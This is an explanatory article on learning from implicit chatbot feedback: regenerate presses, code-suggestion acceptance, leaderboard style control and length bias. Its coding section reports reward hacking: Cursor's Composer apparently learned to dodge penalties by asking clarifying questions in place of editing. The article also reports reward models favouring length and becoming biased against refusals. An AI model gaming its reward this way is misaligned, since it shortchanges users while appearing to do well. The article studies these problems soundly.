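If a user regenerates an answer only when it falls in the bottom fifth of what the model produces, the second answer will be better than the first 90% of the time. On a percentile scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), the first answer ranks between 0 and 20, or 10 on average. The second is a fresh draw from the same model, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 0 to 100, and on average 90% of that range lies above the first answer.

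The regenerated answer looks much better than the first, although the model hasn't changed, because the user asked for it after getting an answer worse than the model usually gives. Asking "Was this better?" doesn't remove this effect, because honest users would reply "better" 90% of the time.

Now suppose that half of all presses come from users who want variety, whatever the quality of the first answer. For them, the second answer is better only half the time, so the overall figure is:

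0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70, or 70%

A rule that always labels the second answer as preferred is therefore wrong in 30% of cases. The table compares the three rules on 100 such presses, counting an answer as bad if it falls in the bottom fifth:

| Rule | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer is bad | 60 | 40 |
| The second answer beats the first | 70 | 30 |
| Ask the user, assuming that everyone replies accurately | 100 | 0 |

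The first rule gets 60 right because 10 of the 50 users who wanted variety had, by chance, received a bad answer. Under the second rule, 25 of the 30 errors come from users who wanted variety, and the other five come from dissatisfied users who got an even worse answer. Those five would press the button again, since their new answer is also in the bottom fifth. Dropping pairs in which a dissatisfied user pressed again would remove all five errors, but only about 72% of the remaining labels would be correct. Identifying the requests for variety would improve accuracy much more.

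### When this harms training

The 90% figure is not in itself a problem for a reward model, because the second answer in those pairs really was better and the model can score answers without information about their order. But the examples are narrow. Every pair from a dissatisfied user includes a poor answer, so the model gets little training in distinguishing a good answer from an excellent one.

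Counting requests for variety as rejections makes some labels wrong. If these errors are random, they weaken the training signal without reversing it, as do votes from programmers who always take the top completion. More data can partly make up for them.

Systematic errors harm training more than random ones. If a company counted every regenerated answer as bad, it would mark down poems and lists of names, which people regenerate because they enjoy seeing several. If it instead counted the second answer as better, it would teach the reward model to favour unsafe answers whenever a user regenerated a correct refusal and the second answer complied. Second answers may also differ systematically from first answers. If a product makes its model more random on a retry, for example, a reward model could learn to favour unusual answers even if users don't prefer them.

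### When it spoils comparisons between models

Suppose a company uses model A for first answers and model B for retries, and the two are equally good. Honest users who retry only when A's answer is among its worst fifth will still prefer B's answer 90% of the time. The comparison is unfair to A because it includes only the answers from A that users rejected.

The company can fix this by choosing at random which model writes the retry and asking users to compare the two answers. If A's retries win 90% of the time and B's win 93%, the three-point gap is evidence that B is better at improving on bad answers. Automatic labels can't provide that evidence because they always count the second answer as the winner, so both models score 100%.

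Companies can also compare how often users regenerate each model's answers if they assign users to models at random and show everyone the same screen. They should still exclude retries caused by technical failures. Suppose users regenerate 4% of answers from both model A and model B, but B's connection fails on another 1% of requests and users retry those too. B will have 25% more retries than A even though its answers are just as good.

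### Early chatbots that learned from behaviour

The best-known tests of these labels date from 2023 and used models that are now obsolete. Irvine and colleagues trained small reward models on logs from Chai, an app where users talked to chatbots that played friends, mentors or fictional characters. The logs recorded whether the conversation continued and whether the user regenerated a reply. They also included star ratings, which Chai requested for 5% of replies. For each message, a chatbot based on the open model GPT-J wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted reward.

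In a 30-day A/B test, the team gave separate groups of new users one of three reward models or none. The table shows the changes relative to the group without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
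| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 10% of new users would normally have stayed, a 30% gain means 13% stayed. The margins of error were about 4.5 points each, so the difference between the last two retention figures could be due to chance.

The model trained to predict retries kept about twice as many extra users as the one trained to predict continued conversation, although it hardly lengthened conversations. This is good evidence that the button presses contained useful information, even though some were requests for variety. But the model didn't reduce retries any more than the other two did, so it is unclear why it retained more users. Users' behaviour also depends on more than the replies. In another test, a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

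Retention matters to a company, but users can return to a chatbot that treats them badly. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, looked for such side effects in BlenderBot's public logs. They trained classifiers to predict several reactions, including whether the user would reply at all, write a long reply or sound joyful. For each signal, a version of the chatbot wrote 20 candidate messages and used the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers compared these messages with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for bad behaviour:

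| Signal used to choose messages | Controversial | Unfriendly | Crowdworkers preferred new / original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 17% | 9% | Not applicable |
| The user replies | 24.5% | 12.5% | 32% / 33% |
| The reply has at least 20 words | 17% | 12.5% | 43% / 31% |
| The reply is joyful and has at least five words | 8.5% | 6% | 36.5% / 27% |

Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial messages may provoke users into replying once more. Crowdworkers preferred the chatbot by the largest margin when it was rewarded for long replies from users, but this also made it unfriendly more often, so an overall preference can hide a specific fault. Rewarding joy halved the number of controversial messages, though the researchers note that it could discourage discussion of serious subjects. Chai predicted whether a conversation would continue, much as BlenderBot predicted whether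 a user would reply, but Chai's test didn't measure these side effects.

### Learning from the next message

Users can explain what was wrong with an answer in a follow-up message, which they can't do by pressing a button. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether those explanations improve training. They took answers that had drawn complaints in two public chat collections and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two sets of replacements, one from the original request alone and the other with the first answer and the complaint as well. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set.

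Including the complaint gave better results in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test with 80 short two-part questions, but worse results in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. For Vicuna trained on WildChat conversations, the MT-Bench score rose from 6.38 to 6.86 when the replacements took account of the complaint, while the WildBench score fell from 28.0 to 23.4. One possible explanation is that WildBench's requests are already clear, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

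The study also gives reason to doubt that a second answer is better than the first. In Chatbot Arena conversations, a reward model that was given the user's complaint rated the original chatbot's reply to it above the chatbot's first answer only 58% of the time. The figure was 25% when the reward model was given only the original request. For WildChat, it was 74% with the complaint included. The chatbot wrote these second answers in response to the complaint rather than generating them afresh from the original request, and a reward model may judge them differently from the user. Still, when a chatbot can't fix its mistake, its second answer will often be no better than the first.

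Praise was no more reliable as a label. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found users praising chatbots for complying with inappropriate requests. Refusals explain little of the negative feedback, because they made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among other answers.

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had more success with WildChat. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The team used a language model to sort follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction, counted follow-up questions that showed engagement as mildly positive, and discarded those that remained unclear. This left 186,000 labelled answers for training a reward model.

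The larger of their two reward models, with eight billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore superficial style. The best conventional reward model in the comparison scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, another test, the team's larger model scored 86.0%, well below the best model's 95.1%. The team then used their larger model to train an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, whose average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Training with an established reward model instead raised the average to 60.4.

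The success depended on cleaning the labels carefully. Users sometimes complained when a chatbot had correctly refused a request, and the team found and corrected 572 such labels, equal to about 0.3% of the final dataset. Without this step, the smaller reward model became biased against refusing. Its score for recognising correct refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its score for favouring helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

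The two studies are compatible. Liu and colleagues used complaints to rewrite answers, while Peng and colleagues used follow-ups to grade answers and discarded the unclear follow-ups. A team that has only regenerate presses can't filter this way, because it has no user comments to help it tell justified complaints about refusals from unjustified ones.

### Accepted and rejected code

Coding assistants collect implicit feedback whenever they suggest code. Accepting a suggestion is closer to a judgement than regenerating an answer is, because the programmer chooses to keep the code. Copilot Arena's votes suggest that habit also plays a part. Cursor has trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept its suggestions, but reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several ways this signal can mislead.

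A company can raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Suppose programmers accept 31 of 100 suggestions. If a filter hides 40 suggestions, including four that programmers would have accepted, they accept 27 of the remaining 60. The acceptance rate rises from 31% to 45%, even though programmers have lost four useful suggestions.

A similar pattern appeared at JetBrains, which makes programming software. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) tested filters that predict whether a programmer will accept a suggestion. Acceptance rates rose by 33% to 48% in three programming languages, but the share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%. With only 62 to 151 users in each group, the falls weren't statistically significant. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* also warns that companies can inflate acceptance rates by suggesting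 less. Cognition held the frequency of suggestions constant and aimed to increase the amount of code programmers accepted.

Filters that hide code suggestions also bias the data for the next model, because programmers can't accept or reject suggestions they never see. De Moor and colleagues switched off their existing filters to collect new training data, but this made the product noticeably worse for the affected users, which limited how much data the team could collect. The team also counted pressing Escape, clicking elsewhere or moving the cursor separately from continuing to type, because deliberately cancelling a suggestion is stronger evidence of annoyance.

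Acceptance depends on the programmer as well as the code. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. Programmers who had accepted more suggestions in the past week were more likely to accept the next one, and this was among the strongest predictors of acceptance. Cognition's users also disagreed about what they wanted, with some calling a model "too aggressive" and others calling it "not bold enough". An analyst should therefore compare suggestions shown to the same programmer or assign programmers to models at random. Otherwise, a model may have a higher acceptance rate because its users accept almost everything.

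Whether code survives is a better signal than the initial key press, but models can exploit that as well. Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, partly on the edits it makes. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. They changed the reward after noticing that it was editing less. An early version of GitHub Copilot's training produced overly long suggestions full of comments, so the team added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

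### Making the press easier to interpret

Separate buttons can identify some motives for regenerating without an extra question. Dartmouth's guide to its chat service, *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?*, lists a retry menu with "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". AI Design Patterns' *Response Refinement*, a gallery of screen designs, describes a ChatGPT menu with the same three options plus "Search the web" and "Think longer".

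A "Show me another" button would reduce the largest source of errors in the worked example. If 40 of the 50 users who wanted variety chose it, the other 10 would still press the ordinary retry button, along with the 50 dissatisfied users. The second answer would then be better in 45 + 5 = 50 of 60 cases, or 83%, up from 70%.

Each design also adds its own bias:

| Design | What it adds | Bias it can introduce |
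|---|---|---|
| "Show me another" | Separates variety from dissatisfaction | Polite or hurried users may choose it after a bad answer |
| "Shorter" and "More detail" | Shows what the user wanted changed | Draws attention to length and may hide complaints about accuracy |
| "Search the web" or "Think longer" | Suggests that the answer needed more work | Compares two ways of producing an answer, not two equal draws |
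| Menu of reasons | Can separate errors, refusals and dull answers | Favours options near the top and loses users who skip the menu |
| "Better, worse or the same?" | Replaces a guess with a judgement | Represents only users who reply |

When a user presses a "Shorter" button, the second answer in the resulting pair may be better for that user and worse for most others. The training record should include the instruction to shorten along with the original request. Without that instruction, the reward model is trained on pairs where a short answer is preferred to a long one for no stated reason, and it may learn to prefer short answers for all requests.

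A menu of reasons for regenerating should be optional and appear after the new answer has started to load, so that users can retry without explaining why. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* warns that users who can't avoid giving feedback may give meaningless responses. The menu should include "I just wanted another version" and "Something else". It doesn't need an option for failed connections if the software records them automatically.

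Asking users to compare the two answers gives the most useful label for training. A company could ask after a random sample of retries, keep both answers on screen, and offer "better", "worse", "about the same" and "I didn't see the first answer". It should still track who replies. If dissatisfied users in the worked example replied twice as often as those who wanted variety, the share answering "better" would be 77% instead of 70%.

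## Setting the length and formatting of answers

A "Shorter" button changes an answer the user has already seen. By then the company has usually decided how long and how heavily formatted its answers should be, which limits what users can like, reject or compare. If the company in the earlier tax example had told its chatbot to answer simple questions in one sentence, the log would not contain the complaint about length.

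### Length before the vote

Developers can cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a model's answer. The cap cuts off longer answers mid-sentence, and a user who dislikes such an answer may be objecting to the cutoff. Developers can also ask for brevity or bullet points in the system prompt, and users can adjust style through settings like ChatGPT's. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question and rate answers of very different lengths. An analyst who doesn't record the settings may mistake the resulting difference in ratings for a difference in taste.

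The screen affects how much of an answer people read. Suppose a chatbot shows the first 150 words and hides the rest behind a "Show more" button, which 30% of users press. A serious mistake in the hidden part can influence at most 30% of the ratings. The screen also affects how formatting looks. Models mark headings, lists and bold type with symbols from a notation called Markdown. Some screens show text between double asterisks in bold, while others print the asterisks, so the same answer can look tidy in one product and cluttered in another.

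A narrow default also limits what researchers can learn from the data. If every answer in a log is 300 to 400 words long, no number of votes will show whether users would have preferred 50-word answers.

Public rankings depend on such defaults too. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) lets developers choose the system prompt for their models, so they can influence how wordy the answers are. The site also lists some models separately for each level of reasoning effort. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Claude Opus 5 joined the text ranking twice in July 2026, at "high" and at "max". Visitors vote on a model in a particular configuration, and the same model may do better or worse in a product with other settings.

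### Comparisons in the middle of a conversation

Scale AI collects the votes for its Showdown ranking inside a chat application, where registered users talk to models from several companies and can switch between them at any time. The application occasionally offers users a comparison of two answers, which they can skip before seeing either one, so they can't be skipping because the pair looks dull or difficult. Being in a hurry or annoyed with the conversation so far may still affect whether they accept.

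One answer comes from the model the user was already talking to, which Scale AI calls the in-flow model. The other comes from an opponent, chosen with priority for pairs of models that have few votes or uncertain results. The two answers appear side by side, without the models' names, as the models write them. The user chooses left, right, "both good" or "both bad". The application then reveals the names, continues the conversation from the winning answer (or from the in-flow model's answer after a tie) and suggests switching to the winner.

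These votes come from real conversations in which the in-flow model wrote some or all of the earlier answers, so its opponent has to fit into a conversation that began in another model's style. The user may also have chosen the in-flow model deliberately. Scale AI therefore adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula to account for which model is in-flow.

Length was strongly related to the votes. The left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 English words) longer than the right-hand one, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Ties count separately, so if it makes no difference which side an answer is on, about 13% of these comparisons were ties, and the longer answer won 77% of the rest.

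Those rates mix the effect of length with the effects of every other difference between models that give short answers and models that give long ones. To separate them, Scale AI added three variables to its formula: the differences between the answers in number of tokens, number of Markdown elements and loading time. Users tended to prefer answers that were longer, more formatted and slower to load. The table shows how some models' ranks changed when Scale AI controlled for each difference alone and for all three together. Models can share a rank because a model's rank depends only on how many rivals clearly beat it.

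| Model (September 2025) | No control | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length control. OpenAI's o3 gained four places from the formatting control, probably because it often wrote plain text and Scale AI showed users the models' raw output without asking for Markdown. One sentence in the system prompt requesting Markdown might have raised o3's rank without any change to the model.

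### Why slower answers won

People generally dislike waiting, but Scale AI guesses that users prefer slower answers because they associate a longer wait with deeper thought. It also warns that a factor missing from its formula could explain the link between slower answers and user preference.

One rival explanation is that slow answers were better. In Scale AI's own data, Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on harder requests. If the extra time improves an answer, controlling for loading time removes part of the model's real advantage, which may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh. Users may also favour whichever answer finishes last, because they have just been reading it.

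Testing these explanations requires delays unrelated to the answer. Zihan Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait*, found such delays on the French site compar:IA. When many people use a company's servers at once, its models write more slowly for everyone. The researchers calculated how slow each answer was for its model and length, then isolated the part of the delay predictable from the same model's speed for other visitors that day.

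Across 80,205 votes, these delays gave answers no detectable advantage. The 95% interval for the effect of doubling the time ran from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. The result counts against both Scale AI's guess and the idea that the last answer to finish wins. But compar:IA shows neither answer until both models have started writing, so visitors can't see that one model paused for longer before its first word. Scale AI's guess may still hold for that kind of pause. Zihan Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Tan and colleagues in which people who waited two seconds for an answer to begin thought it was less thoughtful than people who waited nine or 20 seconds did.

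How an answer appeared on the screen mattered far more than the delay. From March 2026, compar:IA saved money by answering some repeated questions, chosen at random, with an earlier answer from the same model. A new answer took a median of 4.3 seconds to write, while a reused one filled the screen in 0.3 seconds. Among answers to the same question, reuse cut the chance of winning by about 26 percentage points.

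The researchers also compared votes on 265 texts that had been shown both gradually and all at once. Excluding ties, these texts won 57% of votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters were more likely to call the instant copy superficial or incorrect, although the words were identical. A site that stores answers could therefore lower the ratings of the models whose answers it reuses most, unless it displays stored and new answers at the same pace.

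Doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Votes can't capture this effect, because when both models are slow, users may give up on the conversation without either model losing votes.

### Style control, step by step

Chatbot Arena's researchers, then part of a group called LMSYS, published the best-known adjustment for length and formatting in August 2024. Their method, which they call style control, appears in LMSYS's *Does style matter* (2024):

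1. For each vote, record the two models and the winner.
2. Count the tokens, headings, lists and bold passages in both answers.
3. Turn each pair of counts into a relative difference, (A − B)/(A + B), and normalise it.
4. Fit the Bradley–Terry model with these differences as extra terms.
5. Rank the models by their scores alone, leaving out the extra terms.

With only the length term written out, the formula in the fourth step is:

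P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(score A − score B + g × length difference)))

Here g is the length coefficient, which the regression estimates along with the scores. The third step expresses the difference in length as a proportion of the two answers' combined length. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020), but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60). Scale AI uses the plain difference in tokens, which treats both pairs alike.

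Because every model has its own score, the coefficient g mostly measures how the win rate between the same two models changes with the relative length of their answers. If model A wins more often than usual when its answer is longer than usual, g is positive. The adjustment also assumes that this pattern holds for lasting differences between wordy and concise models.

In 2024, length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the formatting features exceeded 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so some of the apparent taste for lists is a taste for length, or for whatever comes with it. The models in the table are obsolete, but their ranks show how much the adjustment can matter:

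| Model (August 2024) | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May version | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had shared sixth place ended up 14 places apart.

### Tone, emoji and the size of the length effect

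In *Does Sentiment Matter Too* (April 2025), Connor Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the regression. They used an AI model to sort the chatbots' tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. The researchers suggest that the latter result reflects requests such as "Roast me".

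Length was still much more important than tone in the regression. Its coefficient was 0.2381, more than five times as large as any other, and the coefficient for emoji was close to zero. For two models with equal scores whose answers differ only in length, a length difference of one unit gives the longer answer this chance of winning:

1/(1 + exp(−0.2381)) = 0.559, or about 56%

The unit is based on the relative difference in length, not on a fixed number of tokens or words. LMSYS's description doesn't define "normalize", but the word usually means dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of the relative difference were 0.3 (an invented figure), an answer of 650 tokens would be one unit longer than an answer of 350. Answers of 800 and 200 tokens would be two units apart, and the longer one would win 62% of the time.

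A shift from 50% to 56% is large for a leaderboard. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, it equals about 41 points. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which describes the site's open-source ranking software, includes a basic ranking of votes released in July 2025. In that ranking, only 63 points separated first place from tenth.

Controlling for style and tone lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's. The Maverick case shows why a leaderboard might want such controls. The leaderboard site said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site then arranged to test the publicly released version.

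### How Arena uses the method in 2026

LMArena still publishes style-controlled scores. In the forum thread *Text style control is out of sync*, a user reported that Gemini Flash 3.5 was missing from the public table, and a maintainer added it by hand. LMArena's ranking software can also compute style-controlled scores, so outsiders can run it on their own votes.

Arena doesn't apply the adjustment everywhere. In August 2025, it switched to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for ranking models that search the web, after finding that style had different effects there. The changelog records no reversal up to late October 2026. A coefficient estimated from ordinary chat may therefore be wrong for other tasks, so a company that copies Arena's method should estimate the coefficient from its own votes.

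In May 2026, Arena added two terms to its regression that are unrelated to style. It had begun to turn a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through, much as Showdown does. In these votes, visitors favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena now estimates both advantages and removes them from the scores. Few people would object to that, because being on the left doesn't make an answer better, but whether to correct for length is harder to judge.

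### Bias, cause of quality or sign of quality

Suppose model A's answers are always one unit longer than model B's, and A wins 60% of the votes. Subtracting the length effect lowers A's win rate to 54%. If A had won 55% of the votes, the same adjustment would lower its rate to 49% and put B ahead. The correct ranking depends on why longer answers win more votes.

Length may be a bias if users take a long answer for a thorough one without reading it closely, and then the adjusted figure of 54% is fairer. But length may also improve an answer, if the longer one contains a warning or an example that the shorter one lacks. In that case 60% is the fairer figure for A, and the adjustment removes credit for useful content. Length may also be a sign of quality, because a model that works through a problem step by step is more likely to get it right and also writes more. Shortening its answer afterwards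 might do no harm, but subtracting the length effect would still remove some of the credit for being right.

These explanations can all be true. If half of the length effect is bias and half is merit, A's fair win rate is 57%. The votes alone can't show how much each explanation contributes, because all three predict that longer answers win. LMSYS acknowledges this, calling its analysis observational and noting that step-by-step reasoning, for example, could both improve an answer and lengthen it. Its researchers hoped to run randomised trials.

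In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) treat length as a mediator, a step on the causal path from the model to the vote. A model can win directly, through the content of its answers, or indirectly, by writing more. Their adjustment removes the indirect path by estimating what the preference would be if both answers had the same length. But calling that path undesirable is a value judgement. If a model uses the extra length to give more information, the indirect path includes some of what users want.

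For some pairs of answers, there is no natural way to say which would be preferred if both were the same length. A one-line reply and a full tutorial have different purposes, and a tutorial cut to one line is no longer a tutorial. Dubois and colleagues list this equal-length comparison as one of the simplifying assumptions of their method.

### Experiments that change the length

Researchers can change the length of answers on purpose and see what else changes. AlpacaEval, the test that Dubois and colleagues adjusted, uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. The researchers told one version of GPT-4 to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. Compared with the same model's ordinary answers, the concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%. After the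 adjustment, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%.

One sentence in the prompt therefore moved the same model's score by 41 points. The adjustment removed most of that difference, but the concise answers still lost. They may have left out something useful, or the adjustment may have been too weak.

The adjusted test also ranked models more like Chatbot Arena's human voters did, with a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94. Those votes weren't adjusted for length at the time, so the improvement suggests that the AI judge favored longer answers more than people did. People may still have had some of the same bias.

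Developers can exploit a correction for answer length, just as they can exploit a preference for long answers. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. A simple adjustment for length treated the losses as effects of length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length effects lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

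Short answers can also lose important content. In the experiments in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), chatbots answered requests with or without a stored note that the user preferred short answers. The researchers checked whether the answers kept the facts that mattered for the user's decision:

| Model | Median words, without and with the note | Critical facts kept | Optional facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
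| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478, then 84 | 88%, then 70% | 45%, then 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530, then 152 | 96%, then 89% | 61%, then 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258, then 144 | 94%, then 87% | 57%, then 41% |

Most of the loss came from the shorter length, which is good evidence that length can improve quality. Much of the text in long answers was also dispensable, since Gemini kept four-fifths of the critical facts it had included before, even though the median length of its answers fell by 82%. Nobody voted on these answers, so the experiment can't show whether users would have noticed the missing facts.

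### What people's ratings add

Voters clearly prefer longer answers, even when the models being compared stay the same. On compar:IA, when the same two models were compared in the same month, an answer 2.7 times as long as its rival had an advantage of 13.9 percentage points. That is nearly ten points per doubling of length, if each doubling has the same effect.

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the same three researchers, Zihan Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), found a similar pattern when they reanalysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated on a 100-point scale in 2023. Among answers to the same request, after adjusting for differences between models, answers that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average. When both answers came from the same model later in a conversation, the difference was 1.8 points. People also perceived longer answers as more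 factual and informative, as would be expected whether length misleads readers or carries real information.

The median answer in that data had only 57 words, and people who prefer 100 words to 50 may not prefer 1,000 to 500. People also wanted different lengths. The researchers' software detected requests for longer answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%, although it missed most such requests. Length affected ratings less among those who asked for shorter answers, and more when the prompt itself was long. A single coefficient for everyone therefore corrects too much for some users and prompts, and too little for others.

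The evidence of bias is stronger in high-stakes uses. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers about clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer, even when they were no better on the measures most important for safety. Bansal and colleagues' raters likewise scored denser answers higher.

Longer answers don't do better on every measure. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), each extra 100 words in a tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. The study didn't vary length experimentally, so confused students may have received longer explanations. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no link between answer length and changes in users' confidence, but it measured persuasion, and people can prefer an answer that doesn't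 persuade them.

The evidence is consistent with users preferring longer answers partly out of bias and partly on merit, in proportions that depend on the task. A trial could narrow down those proportions by randomly assigning the same model to write short or long answers, collecting users' votes, and having experts check both versions for errors and omissions. Until a company has such results, it should publish the ordinary and length-adjusted rankings together. The ordinary ranking shows which answers users chose as written, while the adjusted one estimates which they would have chosen if the answers had been equally long. A large gap between the two is a reason to read the answers.

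### When reward models learn length

The dispute matters more in training than in ranking, because a model can always write a longer answer. A reward model trained on votes that usually favour longer answers can treat length as a proxy for quality, and it may rely on length even more when its labels are corrupted. Zihan Chen and colleagues cite work by Singhal and colleagues, among others, showing that models trained to predict human preferences favour longer answers.

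Trained chatbots show the effect too. In the AlpacaEval ranking of March 2024, open models trained with RLHF fell furthest when scores were adjusted for answer length. One of them, based on a Mistral model, used a reward model to pick the best of 16 candidate answers. Its answers were nearly twice as long as GPT-4's on average, and it fell eight places after the adjustment, while GPT-4 rose eight. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on fine-tuning models to individual users' preferences, the fine-tuned models' answers were about 300 characters (roughly a third) longer. *PRISM-X* therefore estimated users' preferences both with and without a control for length.

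Style control can't detect a drift toward longer answers if every developer follows it. The regression uses the difference in length between two answers relative to their total length, and that ratio stays the same if all models double their output. Votes would still show which long answer people prefer, but to find out whether they want long answers at all, a company has to keep showing short ones to some users.

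## Testing whether the interface changes people's judgements

A company that keeps showing short answers to some users, so that it can compare their votes with everyone else's, is already running an experiment on its interface. The same method works for button labels, rating scales, question wording and position. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update compared two models on the same screen. An interface test does the reverse, keeping the model and changing the screen. It has five steps:

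1. Log what each person saw, where it was and for how long.
2. Change one element at a time, and choose at random who sees which version.
3. Have some people judge the same pair again with the order reversed.
4. Include some pairs in which the two answers are identical.
5. Compare the labels from each version, then compare models trained on them.

### Logging what was on the screen

The log should cover every answer shown, including those that got no feedback, because the analyst needs them to calculate a feedback rate for each version. For each answer, it should record the exact text, the model, the version of the screen, the wording of the question and options, when the answer started and finished appearing, and how long it stayed in view. It should also record where the answer appeared on the user's screen, since two columns on a laptop may become a stack on a phone.

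Analysts can rarely add these details later. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most widely used preference datasets can't support such tests, partly because the same person seldom rates the same answer twice.

### Changing one element at a time

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators labelled short quotes with or without suggestions from a language model. One version of the screen introduced the suggestions with "Suggested tags:" and another with "Suggested tags from AI:", so any difference between those two groups comes from the words "from AI". A third version highlighted the suggested labels in advance. If the researchers had added the words and the highlighting together, they couldn't have told which one affected people's labels.

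Researchers can change the order of two answers with every vote, but they should keep each user on one version of a rating scale or button label, since switching between versions would confuse people and reveal the test.

Studies also need to randomise which model's answer appears first. In the training data described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. They may have been more impressed by whichever answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Randomising the order would have ruled out the second explanation.

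In a live product, a new design can change who votes as well as how they vote. If the question "Which answer is more accurate?" puts off hurried users, the old and new versions collect votes from different kinds of people. A team should compare response rates before it compares votes. It can also give both versions to paid annotators who must judge every pair of answers, so that only framing bias remains.

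An interface that pushed everyone in the same direction would still score well on a test of repeatability, so a high score doesn't show that the interface is neutral. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, collected judgements on the same pairs of answers with and without a label, using the same interface and random order. It tested repeatability by repeatedly splitting the judgements into random halves and comparing the preferences in each half. The reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it, where 1 is perfect.

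### How many votes a test needs

Detecting a small interface effect requires many votes. The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power, which means the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the design has no effect and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size.

Suppose a team wants to know whether users favour the left-hand answer, and wants to detect a preference of 53%. With the order randomised, a neutral screen would give 50%. The number of votes needed is about:

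7.84 × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 2,200

Here 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. The 0.25 is the variance of an evenly split vote, and the 0.03 is the three-point effect.

Now suppose the team wants to know whether a new design changes a model's win rate from 50% to 52%. It needs two groups of users, each with about this many votes:

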